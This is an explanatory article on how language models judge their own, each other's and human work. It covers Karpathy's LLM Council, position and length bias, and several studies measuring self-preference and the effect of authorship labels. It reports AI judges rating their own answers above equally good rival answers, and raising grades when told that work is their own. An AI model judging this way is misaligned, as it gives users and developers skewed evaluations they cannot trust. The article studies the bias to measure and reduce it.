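# How language models judge their own work, each other's work and human work

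## What happens when models are asked to judge each other's work?

Language models are the programs that write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people also use them to judge work. A developer might ask a model which of two chatbots gives better answers, or a user might ask one for a second opinion on another model's plan. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It costs far less than asking people, but as with human reviewers, the model may have written one of the pieces it is judging, or may treat a piece differently because of who wrote it.

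Users' reports conflict on whether models favor their own answers. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published LLM Council, a small program in which several models answer a question and then rank one another's answers with the names removed. The technology news outlet VentureBeat quoted him as saying the models were "surprisingly willing to select another LLM's response as superior to their own". At least one other amateur contest that year, which also removed the names, had the same result.

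Other users report the opposite, that a model asked to compare its plan with a rival plan will usually find reasons why its own is better. If it is told that a competitor's model wrote the rival plan, they say, it comes up with a missing assumption or a neglected risk. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, posted an example that fits neither account neatly, an excerpt from the working notes that Google's Gemini produced while reviewing another model's comments on its code. The excerpt begins with sarcasm about the "competition", followed by an admission that one of the comments is "a solid catch".

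All of this evidence is anecdotal. Karpathy says only "quite often", and the users who report the opposite give no counts either. But the two kinds of report come from rather different set-ups, which helps to explain why both could be true.

### Inside the LLM Council

Karpathy wrote the program over a weekend, largely with AI assistants, because he wanted to read a book with a panel of models. The default panel was GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.0 Pro from Google, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic and Grok 4 from xAI. Karpathy wrote that the program "essentially looks like ChatGPT" to its user (Language Log, *LLM Council*, 2025), but it processes each question in three stages.

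First the program sends the question to all four models at once, and each answers without seeing the others.

The program then replaces the names on the answers with labels, Response A to Response D, and sends the full set to every member. It asks each member to explain what each response does well and poorly, then rank them all from best to worst. The set includes the member's own answer, which the prompt doesn't identify. No member sees another's ranking before giving its own, so the council does not test whether models abandon their own answers under the influence of their peers. The program then averages each answer's rankings, so an answer that the four judges rank first, first, second and third has an average rank of 1.75.

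Finally, a "chairman" model receives the question, the answers, the reviews and the rankings, and writes a single reply for the user. The chairman can see which model wrote each answer, and because Karpathy made Gemini 3 the chairman, one of those answers is Gemini's. His remark about models preferring a rival applies to the anonymous ranking, not to this final step.

When Karpathy read book chapters with the council, the members consistently praised GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and put Claude last. He found GPT-5.1 "too wordy" and preferred Gemini, whose output he called "condensed and processed". VentureBeat took this as a sign that the models may share biases, perhaps towards length, certain formatting or a confident tone. The ranking could also reflect real differences in quality. Willison wrote that the model people considered best changed five times in November 2025 alone, though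 he said this judgment rested "mostly on vibes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 was considered best at the start of the month, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 then overtook it. This is weak support for the models' ranking, because Willison was thinking mainly of coding and Karpathy was reading books. Still, a disagreement between one reader and four models does not settle who judged better.

### Judges, turns and labels

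In this literature, a judge is a language model asked to score, compare or criticise a piece of work. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and says which is better. In pointwise scoring, it sees one answer and gives it a grade, such as 7 out of 10. The council's ranking extends pairwise comparison, since ranking four answers implies a verdict on each of the six pairs. A pairwise judge may favour whichever answer comes first. A pointwise judge avoids this because it sees only one answer, but it may well give two rival plans the same grade, which doesn't help the user choose between them.

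Where the work appears in the conversation also matters. A chat reaches the model as a list of messages, or turns, each marked as coming from the user or from the assistant (the model itself). If a user gets a plan from a model and then pastes in a rival plan for comparison, the model's own plan is in an assistant turn, as part of what it has already told the user, while the rival plan is in a user turn. The council avoids this difference because the program opens a new conversation for the ranking and puts all four answers into a single user turn. That conversation contains no record that a member wrote, for instance, Response B.

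The remaining choice is whether to name the authors. An authorship label is a statement in the prompt, true or false, of who produced the work. Blind evaluation omits the label, but a model may still guess the author, and even a wrong guess can affect its verdict. In the notes that Willison posted, Gemini wrote of the comments on its code, "This smells like Claude", then considered whether the comments might be its own and whether the user was testing it.

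### Order and length

A model that compares two answers may favor one because of its position or length. Suppose a user asks a model to judge two plans for moving a small firm's customer records to a new database over a weekend. Plan X lists five steps in five lines. Plan Y covers the same steps in two pages, with headings and a table of risks. If the judge picks X when X comes first and Y when Y comes first, it is showing position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, unless its answers simply vary from run to run. If it picks Y in both orders, position doesn't explain the choice, but length bias might. Length bias (also called verbosity bias) is a preference for the longer answer because it is longer.

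Couch (2025), in *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements*, looked for biases in 882 blind pairwise verdicts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Qwen 2.5 wrote short pieces of code for drawing charts, and took turns as judge, with a correct solution in the prompt for reference. Couch randomized the order of the answers and instructed the judges not to let order or length influence them, but each judge still chose the first answer about 75% of the time.

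Suppose, as a simplification, that the judge takes the first answer regardless of content in a share *p* of the comparisons and looks only at content in the rest. Because the order is random, the first answer wins half of the remaining cases, so *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.75, and *p* is one half. On this reading, half of the verdicts had nothing to do with the code. Couch warned that the data have very limited practical use, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the 75% is not a reliable estimate for current judges. A more lasting finding is that telling a judge to ignore the order may not work. Li, Patel and Du (2023) noted the same of earlier models in *PRD*.

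Judges are usually expected to favour longer answers, but Couch's judges chose the longer answer only 15 to 20% of the time. The task asked only for code, so longer answers were often worse, padded with colours and labels that nobody had requested. The percentage therefore cannot show whether the judges were responding to length or quality. Karpathy's result for the wordy GPT-5.1 has the same problem in reverse, since the model's longer answers may also have contained more insight.

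The judges in this experiment picked their own answer about half the time, as a judge with no preference would. Li and colleagues, by contrast, treat favouring one's own answers as the most important bias of model judges. Couch suggested that this kind of code leaves little room for a model to show its taste. Position bias may also have hidden a preference for the judge's own work. If half of the verdicts went to the first answer simply because it came first, a judge that chose its own work in 60% of the other half would have chosen it only 55% of the time overall.

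The standard remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders. Li and colleagues built this into peer rank, a forerunner of the council in which every model both competes and reviews, and answers are anonymous. A reviewer records −1 if the first answer is better, 0 for a tie and 1 if the second is better. With *Q* questions and *C* contestants, each contestant goes through 2*Q*(*C* − 1) comparisons per reviewer, where the 2 accounts for the two orders. Its win rate is the number of wins plus half the number of ties, divided by that total. If a judge always picks the first plan, X and Y each get one win and one loss, so both have a win rate of one half, the same as if the judge had called a tie both times.

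Peer rank then gives the better contestants more weight as reviewers. All reviewers start with equal weight, and each contestant's score is the weighted average of the win rates the reviewers gave it. The method rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and they sum to 1, uses them as the reviewers' weights in the next round, and repeats this until the scores stop changing. The method counts each model's votes for itself; when Li and colleagues removed those votes, the results got worse. They report that the method brought the rankings closer to those of human annotators.

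The weighting is based on the assumption that good writers make good judges. If all the models on the panel prefer long answers, the wordiest one gains the most weight, and its votes then push the ranking further towards long answers. Other reviewers can't offset this shared preference the way they can offset a model's bias towards its own work. If that is what happened with GPT-5.1, more votes from similar models would not have moved the council closer to Karpathy's view.

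The council's program letters the answers in the order it stores them and shows every judge that same order. If that order followed the list in Karpathy's description, GPT-5.1 was always Response A, and a bias towards the first answer would have helped it with all four judges. Such a bias cannot fully explain the ranking, because Grok was last on the list but Claude ranked last. A later version of the program, *Multi-model LLM deliberation with anonymized peer review*, shuffles the answers before the models rank them.

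### Four influences on a verdict

Suppose now that the judge picks the longer database plan, Y, in both orders. At least four things could have moved it.

When a model compares two plans for moving a firm's database, X and Y, several things can affect its verdict. One is the quality of the work. For example, Y's table of risks might point out that the firm's website will keep writing to the old database during the copy, a problem that X misses. Another is style, including length, headings, an assured tone and phrasing close to what the judge itself tends to produce. The stated author can also matter, if the prompt names one, and so can the user's apparent wishes. A user who mentions having worked on Y all week hints that they would like the model to prefer it. A user who pastes in a competitor's plan and asks what is wrong with it is asking for faults, and the model will probably supply some.

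When a model compares two plans, its verdict may depend on their quality, their style, their stated authors or the user's wishes. An experimenter can separate these influences by changing one at a time. To test for quality, the experimenter can plant a known error in one plan and see whether the verdict changes. To test for style, they can cut the longer plan to the length of the other without dropping a step or a warning. To test for the author's influence, they can keep the text and swap the author labels. To test for the influence of the user's wishes, they can keep the text and labels and change only what the user says about the plans. Each test needs many repetitions because the verdict may vary between runs.

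Anecdotes lack this control. Karpathy's judges saw no names, worked in a new conversation, and were told to list good and bad points for every answer. The users who complain of self-serving comparisons had often named the competitor, and some may have asked in the same conversation that produced the model's own plan. Any of these differences, or the difference between book chapters and plans, might explain why the reports conflict. No one independently established which answer was better, so a model that ranked a rival first may have underrated its own answer or may have been correct. People are also more likely to post verdicts that surprised or amused them, which skews the sample.

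Even the phrase "quite often" is hard to interpret. If four answers were equally good, an unbiased judge would rank its own first 25% of the time and a rival's first 75% of the time. A judge that ranked its own first 40% of the time would markedly favour itself, but would still rank a rival first 60% of the time. If GPT-5.1 did write the best answer every time, Gemini, Claude and Grok should have ranked GPT-5.1, a rival, first on every question, and GPT-5.1 should have ranked itself first.

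## Does a model prefer its own answer or another model's?

In blind tests, most recent models rate their own answers somewhat higher than other judges rate the same answers. Researchers call it self-preference when a judge rates its own output above equally good output by others. A few models do the reverse, and the same model can favour itself on one task but not on another. Much of the disagreement depends on who decides that two answers are equally good.

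### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposed that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles. Each model was then shown its own summary beside one by another model or a person. It was asked which was better in one test and which was its own in another. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

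Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, it nearly always answered that it had not written it, even when it had. It put the probability that it was the author at about 4% for its own summaries and about 20% for Llama 2's.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered an explanation the same year that doesn't require recognition. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and tends to pick likely ones. Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a whole text. If the model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

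perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*).

Wataoka and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured its own answers and that model judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, according to a summary in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Low perplexity means that the text is familiar to the model, so the model gives its tokens high probabilities. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, it is 20.

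A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because it chose likely tokens when writing and those tokens are still likely when it reads them as a judge. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about models that write captions for photographs. The researchers had 12 such models caption 4,500 images and score their own and each other's captions. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each writer was, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. One model, LLaVA-1.5, also favoured captions by other models in its family, as one would expect if familiarity matters.

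If familiarity is the cause, removing the names from the answers will not help much, since the style remains.

### Why counting wins is not enough

The simplest test is to count how often a judge picks its own answer, but a model that writes better answers should pick its own more often. Panickssery and colleagues asked people to compare the models' summaries, and people preferred GPT-4's to Llama 2's 63% of the time, so GPT-4 would have matched the human readers by picking its own at that rate. The models, GPT-4 in particular, favoured their own summaries much more than people did.

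This correction needs human verdicts for every new model and task. Two later studies try to do without them. One compares answers of equal quality, and the other compares how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats another model's.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 mostly everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 (the chat version) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, graded all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. The grading cost about $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators.

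Yang and colleagues treat two answers to the same request as equal if their average grades differ by no more than 0.25. On the showerhead question, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer got 9.25 and Kimi K2 Thinking's got 9.375. Both recommended soaking the showerhead in a bag of vinegar.

Each model then judged its own answers against equal answers by other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a vote for its own answer only if it picked that answer both times. A judge whose picks often change with the order will have a low count for any answer, so a low count doesn't show a bias against its own work. To get a baseline, the researchers also gave each judge pairs of equal answers by two other models, treated one answer in each pair as the target, and measured the share of pairs in which the judge picked the target both times. The self-preference score is the share of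 pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times, minus this baseline.

Eight of the 20 models had positive scores, nine had negative scores, and three had scores too close to zero to tell. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, +0.307, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well a model wrote and how much it favoured itself.

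Some of these scores mean very little. Llama 3.2-3B, one of the three models near zero, picked the target both times in fewer than 1% of pairs, so it was almost always choosing by position. To find such judges, the researchers gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better than the other. Seven models failed to pick the better answer at least 80% of the time. These are the results for the other 13:

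| Judge | Picked its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.476 | 0.352 | +0.124 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.499 | 0.399 | +0.100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.504 | 0.415 | +0.090 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
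| Kimi-Linear-48B | 0.314 | 0.357 | −0.043 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 0.125 | 0.242 | −0.117 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

The study's scores by task type don't fit its overall scores. Qwen3-235B Thinking scores +0.124 overall, but at least +0.336 in each of the three task types that make up 86% of the questions. The breakdown can't be relied on until someone explains the discrepancy.

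### What a score of −0.229 means

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares its own answer with another model's and the two have equal grades, it picks its own, whichever answer is shown first, in about 19 of 100 pairs. If it treated its own answer like any other, it would do so in about 42.

The baseline also gives a rough idea of what happens in the remaining 81 pairs. When Claude judges two other models' answers and picks the same one both times, the pair counts towards the baseline only if that answer is the target, which should be true about half the time. A baseline of 42% therefore implies that Claude picks the same answer both times in about 84% of pairs and switches in 16%. If it is equally consistent when one of the answers is its own, then out of 100 pairs it would pick its own answer both times in 19, pick the rival's both times in 65, and switch in 16.

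The figure of 65 is an estimate, not a measurement by Yang and colleagues. In principle, Claude could have picked its own answer and the rival's 19 times each and changed its pick in the other 62 pairs. Its score would still be −0.229, but it would have no preference for rivals. That seems unlikely, since Claude would have had to change its pick about four times as often when its own answer was in the pair as when it wasn't. LongCat's result doesn't have this uncertainty, because it picked its own answer in 74 of 100 pairs and so can have picked the rival's in at most 26.

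Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also on Karpathy's council, so at least one of those four judges may have had a real tendency to choose other models' answers.

### Could the method itself produce the sign?

Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does. A judge that always picks the longer answer, and also writes longer answers than anyone else, would pick its own answer in 100 of 100 pairs. Its baseline would be 50, because the target is the longer answer half the time, so it would score +0.50 without paying any attention to authorship. A judge with the same taste that writes short answers would score −0.50. Claude's negative score could simply mean that it doesn't write the kind of answer it rewards as a judge.

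Biased grades are another possible cause. If GPT-5 and Gemini both favoured Claude's style and graded its answers half a point too high, Claude's answers would be slightly worse than rival answers with the same grade, and a fair Claude would tend to pick the rival answers. Similarly, a fair LongCat would seem to favour itself if the two graders underrated its answers.

Yang and colleagues report two checks, but neither rules this out. First, they varied the permitted difference in grades from 0 to 0.75, and Claude's score stayed between −0.196 and −0.228. But if the graders overrate Claude by a constant amount, they do so even when the two grades are identical. The researchers also had three experts sort 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. The experts agreed with the grades on 79.8% of pairs, a good rate given that the researchers chose difficult cases. But this figure is an average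 over all the models, so it doesn't show whether the mistakes tended to favor Claude.

The grades are also noisy. GPT-5's and Gemini's grades for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap at which two answers count as equal. When a strong writer and a weak writer get the same noisy grade, the strong writer's answer is probably better, because its grade is more likely to be too low. A fair judge that writes well should therefore score slightly above zero, and one that writes badly slightly below. This may explain some of the negative scores, but noise should have raised Claude's score, because its answers were among the better ones.

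A little evidence suggests that GPT-5 overrates Claude. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared the scores that 12 judges gave to 12 models on medical conversations. After a correction for how high GPT-5's scores were overall, GPT-5 scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 2 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did. That equals 0.2 on Yang and colleagues' scale, or 0.1 after averaging with Gemini's scores, if Gemini is neutral. An error of this size seems too small to turn 42 picks into 19. But the task was different, and nobody has measured the error on the 100 requests that Yang and colleagues used. The −0.229 result therefore suggests that Claude rates its own answers lower than GPT-5 and Gemini do, but it does not establish that Claude underrates them.

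### Comparing wrong answers

A judge may pick its own wrong answer over a correct one because it favours its own work or because it is bad at the subject. A model that could not solve a maths problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two explanations. They take a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference model's. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ask again. They measure self-preference as the difference between the two probabilities.

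For example, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers to maths problems with an average probability of 54%, and for the stand-ins' wrong answers with a probability of about 34%. Only the difference, about 20 points, counts as self-preference. Llama 3.1-70B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 28%, but its probability of voting for the stand-ins' was slightly higher, so it showed no self-preference.

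Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, this removed about 90% of the self-preference that the older methods would have reported, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. In the repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' study, when GPT-4 judged summaries that were worse than the alternative, it voted for its own about 48% of the time and for a stand-in's nearly 70% of the time. GPT-4 had done the most to establish the idea of self-preference, but on this measure it voted for its own bad summaries less often than for other models'. The result covers only 163 of GPT-4's summaries and relies on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse.

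A stand-in's wrong answer might be more or less convincing than the judge's. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only stand-ins that had made the same mistake as the judge, and got similar results. Some self-preference remained after the correction. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it voted for a stand-in's. The larger models generally kept more of their bias than the smaller ones. All of the judges are fairly old now, so the 90% figure may not apply to current models.

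The distinction between bias and incompetence matters when choosing a judge, because another model may not have the same bias. It matters less to someone who has already asked Qwen2.5-72B to check its own maths, because the model will endorse its wrong answer about half the time in either case.

### Eight judges and the same medical answers

Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in every judge they tested. They used newer models than the other studies did, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked the eight answers to every question, with the models' names removed and the order shuffled.

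The study's main measure of bias is the average rank that the seven other judges give a model's answer, minus the rank that the model itself gives it. If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. The average bias across all the judges was +1.22 places, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26.

| Judge | Places by which it ranked its own answers higher | Share of rivals it ranked below itself |
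|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The right-hand column again shows that counting wins is misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly every rival, but the panel as a whole also ranked Claude's answers first 69% of the time. The two Qwen models ranked most of their rivals above themselves but still placed their own answers higher than the other judges did.

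The bias a model can show also depends on how highly the other judges rank its answers. A share of 99.4% means that Opus gave its own answers an average rank of 1.04. The other judges gave them about 2.01, so Opus could not have shown a bias of more than about one place. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had much more room to rise. The other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth on average, and Sol ranked them between first and second.

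Another problem is that each of the other judges moves its own answer up the list, which pushes the remaining seven down a little. If all the judges do this to the average extent, a fair judge would appear to favour itself by about 0.15 places. This hardly matters for Sol, but it is about half of Qwen 3.8 27B's bias. In a smaller test in which the judges ranked answers to 100 questions without any grading criteria, Qwen's bias was only +0.16, about what a fair judge would show. The average bias across all eight judges was +1.26, much the same as in the larger test.

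Ansari and colleagues also had the models conduct consultations with a simulated patient. The average bias fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. The physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol may be right about its answers and the other seven judges may be wrong.

### Checking one requirement at a time

Pombal and colleagues tested for self-preference on questions that leave little room for taste. They gave each judge an answer and a single requirement that a program could check, such as "no commas", and asked whether the answer met it. When an answer had failed the requirement, they counted how often the judge said it had passed. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means that the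 judge overlooks its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models.

With simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. With code, where the requirements were tests that the program had to pass, eight of the 12 clearly favoured themselves. GPT-5 was far more forgiving of its own failures than of other models', with a ratio of 20, but it still judged 97% of all the code tests correctly and can have passed at most 5% of other models' failures. The mistakes in GPT-5's code might have been harder to spot because it is a better programmer, but when the researchers compared code that was about equally hard to judge, its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in all but the easiest group.

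They also report that self-preference was more closely related to how well a judge could recognise its own output than to perplexity. This supports Panickssery and colleagues' explanation over that of Wataoka and colleagues, but it is only a correlation. A model with a distinctive style would recognise its own output more easily, and might prefer that style even when it didn't recognise the output as its own.

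This study is especially useful because it includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the most negative score in Yang and colleagues' study. The model's ratio was 0.98 for writing instructions, 0.93 for medical conversations and 1.78 for code. The first two ratios are statistically indistinguishable from 1, so the model showed no clear bias on those tasks, but it strongly preferred its own answers on code. None of the three tasks showed the clear negative bias that Yang and colleagues found.

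Other models do show a negative bias here. On the medical conversations, Llama 4 Maverick overlooked its own failures 0.71 times as often as those of unrelated models. The reference for that task was a majority vote of five models, including Maverick, so the figure is less reliable than those for code.

### What could explain the different results?

The choice of models explains part of the difference. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini as graders, so they left both families out of the competition. In the medical study, the two GPT models had the strongest self-preference. Without the GPT and Gemini judges, the average bias falls from 1.22 places to 0.67. The bias is still positive for both Claude models, but they are a generation newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no model appears in both studies. Anthropic may have changed something between the two generations that affects how Claude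 judges its own work, but the studies can't show whether it did.

Self-preference also depends on how the judge is asked. Yang and colleagues' judges compared two answers and replied with a single letter, while the medical judges saw eight answers, scored each on five criteria and then ranked them. Pombal and colleagues tested several formats on the same writing instructions and found the most self-preference in pairwise comparison. This makes Claude's negative score in a pairwise test harder to explain by format alone. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias of four models by about a third by having the judge compare the answers on separate criteria.

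The task matters too, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on code show. But within medicine, the specialty made little difference. Ansari and colleagues found that the average bias varied by about 0.6 places between specialties, from radiology to family medicine, and by 2.6 places between judges.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that an untested judge, particularly a GPT model, prefers its own answers, but this doesn't always hold. Finding the size of the preference, and sometimes its direction, requires testing that judge on that kind of work. Karpathy's judges could have favored their own answers and still often chosen a rival's. In the medical study, Claude Sonnet 5 ranked an average of 2.8 of its seven rivals ahead of itself, while the other judges ranked about 3.5 of them ahead of it.

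## What changes when the judge is told which model wrote the work?

Most models grade work higher when told that they produced it and lower when told that another model did, even if the statement is false. Real names such as Claude or Gemini have less predictable effects, because a judge may also associate a name with good or bad work.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on labels that do not name a specific model. Chae, Kim and colleagues had models judge choices instead of writing, so that a judge could not recognise the work by its style.

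### Twenty story elements from a pool of 200

Ten models received the same pool of 200 one-sentence story elements, which described events, characters, settings and styles. Each model picked the 20 it judged most useful for a single story and did this 30 times, for 300 selections in all. The models wrote no stories, and every sentence came from the shared pool, so a selection contained none of the model's own phrasing or formatting.

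The selections still reflected each model's taste. A simple classifier compared each selection with the five most similar ones and correctly identified the model that made it 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

All ten models then graded all 300 selections blind. Each model graded each selection three times, scoring it from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, whether the story would be worth telling, and whether the elements depended on one another for their meaning. This produced 9,000 sets of four grades.

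Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average grade than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, with 4.88 for its own and 3.79 for the rest. GPT-5.5 (+0.86) and Claude Opus 4.7 (+0.51) also clearly graded their own higher, while Grok 4.3 (−0.67) and Qwen3.6-35B (−0.90) clearly graded theirs lower.

These raw gaps have the same weakness as counting wins. Nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high grades, so Kimi may simply have chosen well. To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of interest alongside the differences between judges and between the things they judge:

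score = *β*₀ + *β*ₛ × own + judge + selector + selection

"Own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 if another model did. The judge term accounts for how strict each judge is, the selector term for how well each model chooses, and the selection term for the quality of each list. After these adjustments, *β*ₛ is the number of points a judge adds because the selection is its own.

*β*ₛ was +0.18 with all ten judges, but +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Those two barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of their grades fell on two neighbouring numbers. A judge that grades everything alike will seem to favour itself if its own selections are poor, because it gives them its usual grade while other judges grade them lower.

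Although *β*ₛ averaged zero, some judges probably favoured their own selections and others probably marked them down. When Chae and colleagues let *β*ₛ differ between the ten judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 points.

The blind result seems to be weaker evidence against familiarity as a cause of self-preference than Chae and colleagues suggest. They argue that a judge's own selections should suit its taste, but perplexity depends largely on wording, and here the wording was the same for everyone. If a model prefers its own text because of its phrasing, that preference should disappear when models select rather than write. This would also fit the strong blind self-preference that Ansari and colleagues found in written medical answers.

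### The same selection under two labels

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues added labels. For each judge, they paired one of its own selections with another model's selection, choosing pairs whose average blind grades from that judge differed by no more than 0.25 points. The judge then graded every selection again, one at a time. The prompt called the selection "your own selection" in some runs and attributed it to "another language model" in others, and half of these labels were false. With 40 pairs for each of the ten judges and three repetitions, there were 4,800 runs.

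| Who really made the selection | Average grade when labelled the judge's own | Average grade when labelled another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale. The effect was largest for whether the elements depended on one another (+0.57) and for originality (+0.53), and smallest for coherence (+0.29).

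The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Because the researchers had picked pairs that the judge already graded alike, this result shows that the matching worked, but it doesn't by itself show that judges treat their own work like any other. The false labels were more informative, because wrongly telling a judge that another model's selection was its own raised the score as much as correctly labeling the judge's own selection.

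The ten judges did not all respond in the same way. This table shows how far each label moved a judge's average grade from its blind grade:

| Judge | Labelled its own | Labelled another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
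| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six judges raised their grades for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek raised grades only for "own" work, and their changes for "other" work were too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.5 lowered grades only for "other" work. Llama lowered its grades under both labels, but less for "own" work.

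Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "other" label took away about 0.28. This split is less certain than the total of 0.43, because only the labelled prompts included the statement that someone had picked these elements as the most useful for writing a story. That statement could have moved the grades under both labels, which might be what happened with Llama.

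The effect of telling a judge that a selection is its own doesn't follow the judge's blind grades. Grok and Qwen3.6-35B both gave a selection a higher grade when the prompt called it their own, yet they gave their own selections much lower grades than other models' when they didn't know the source. So for these two judges, the label wasn't useful evidence that a selection was better by their standards.

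One possible explanation is that models associate "mine" with "good". *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that models often claim to have written whichever text they consider better. In pairwise tests, a judge's answers to one of the questions "which is yours?" and "which is better?" accounted for 61 to 89% of the variation in its answers to the other. Nobody has shown that the association also works in reverse, but if it does, the words "your own selection" would lead a judge to rate the labeled option higher.

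### Research proposals

Story elements are an unusual thing to judge, so Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling experiment on research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges graded the proposals from 1 to 10, first without labels and then with the same two kinds of label.

The "own" label raised the overall grade by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. As a share of the scale, the effect on the overall grade was about a third of the effect on story selections.

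Chae and colleagues don't explain why feasibility scores moved the other way. Reviewers may see bold ideas as harder to carry out, so a label that makes a proposal seem more novel could also make it seem less feasible. Whatever the reason, telling a judge that it wrote a proposal doesn't raise every score. A user who asks only whether a plan is practical might get a slightly harsher answer from a model that has been told it wrote the plan.

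### When the label is a name

Chae and colleagues deliberately left out the models' names. A prompt that names Claude as an essay's writer tells Gemini both that the essay isn't its own and that it came from Claude in particular. A change in the grade could come from either fact.

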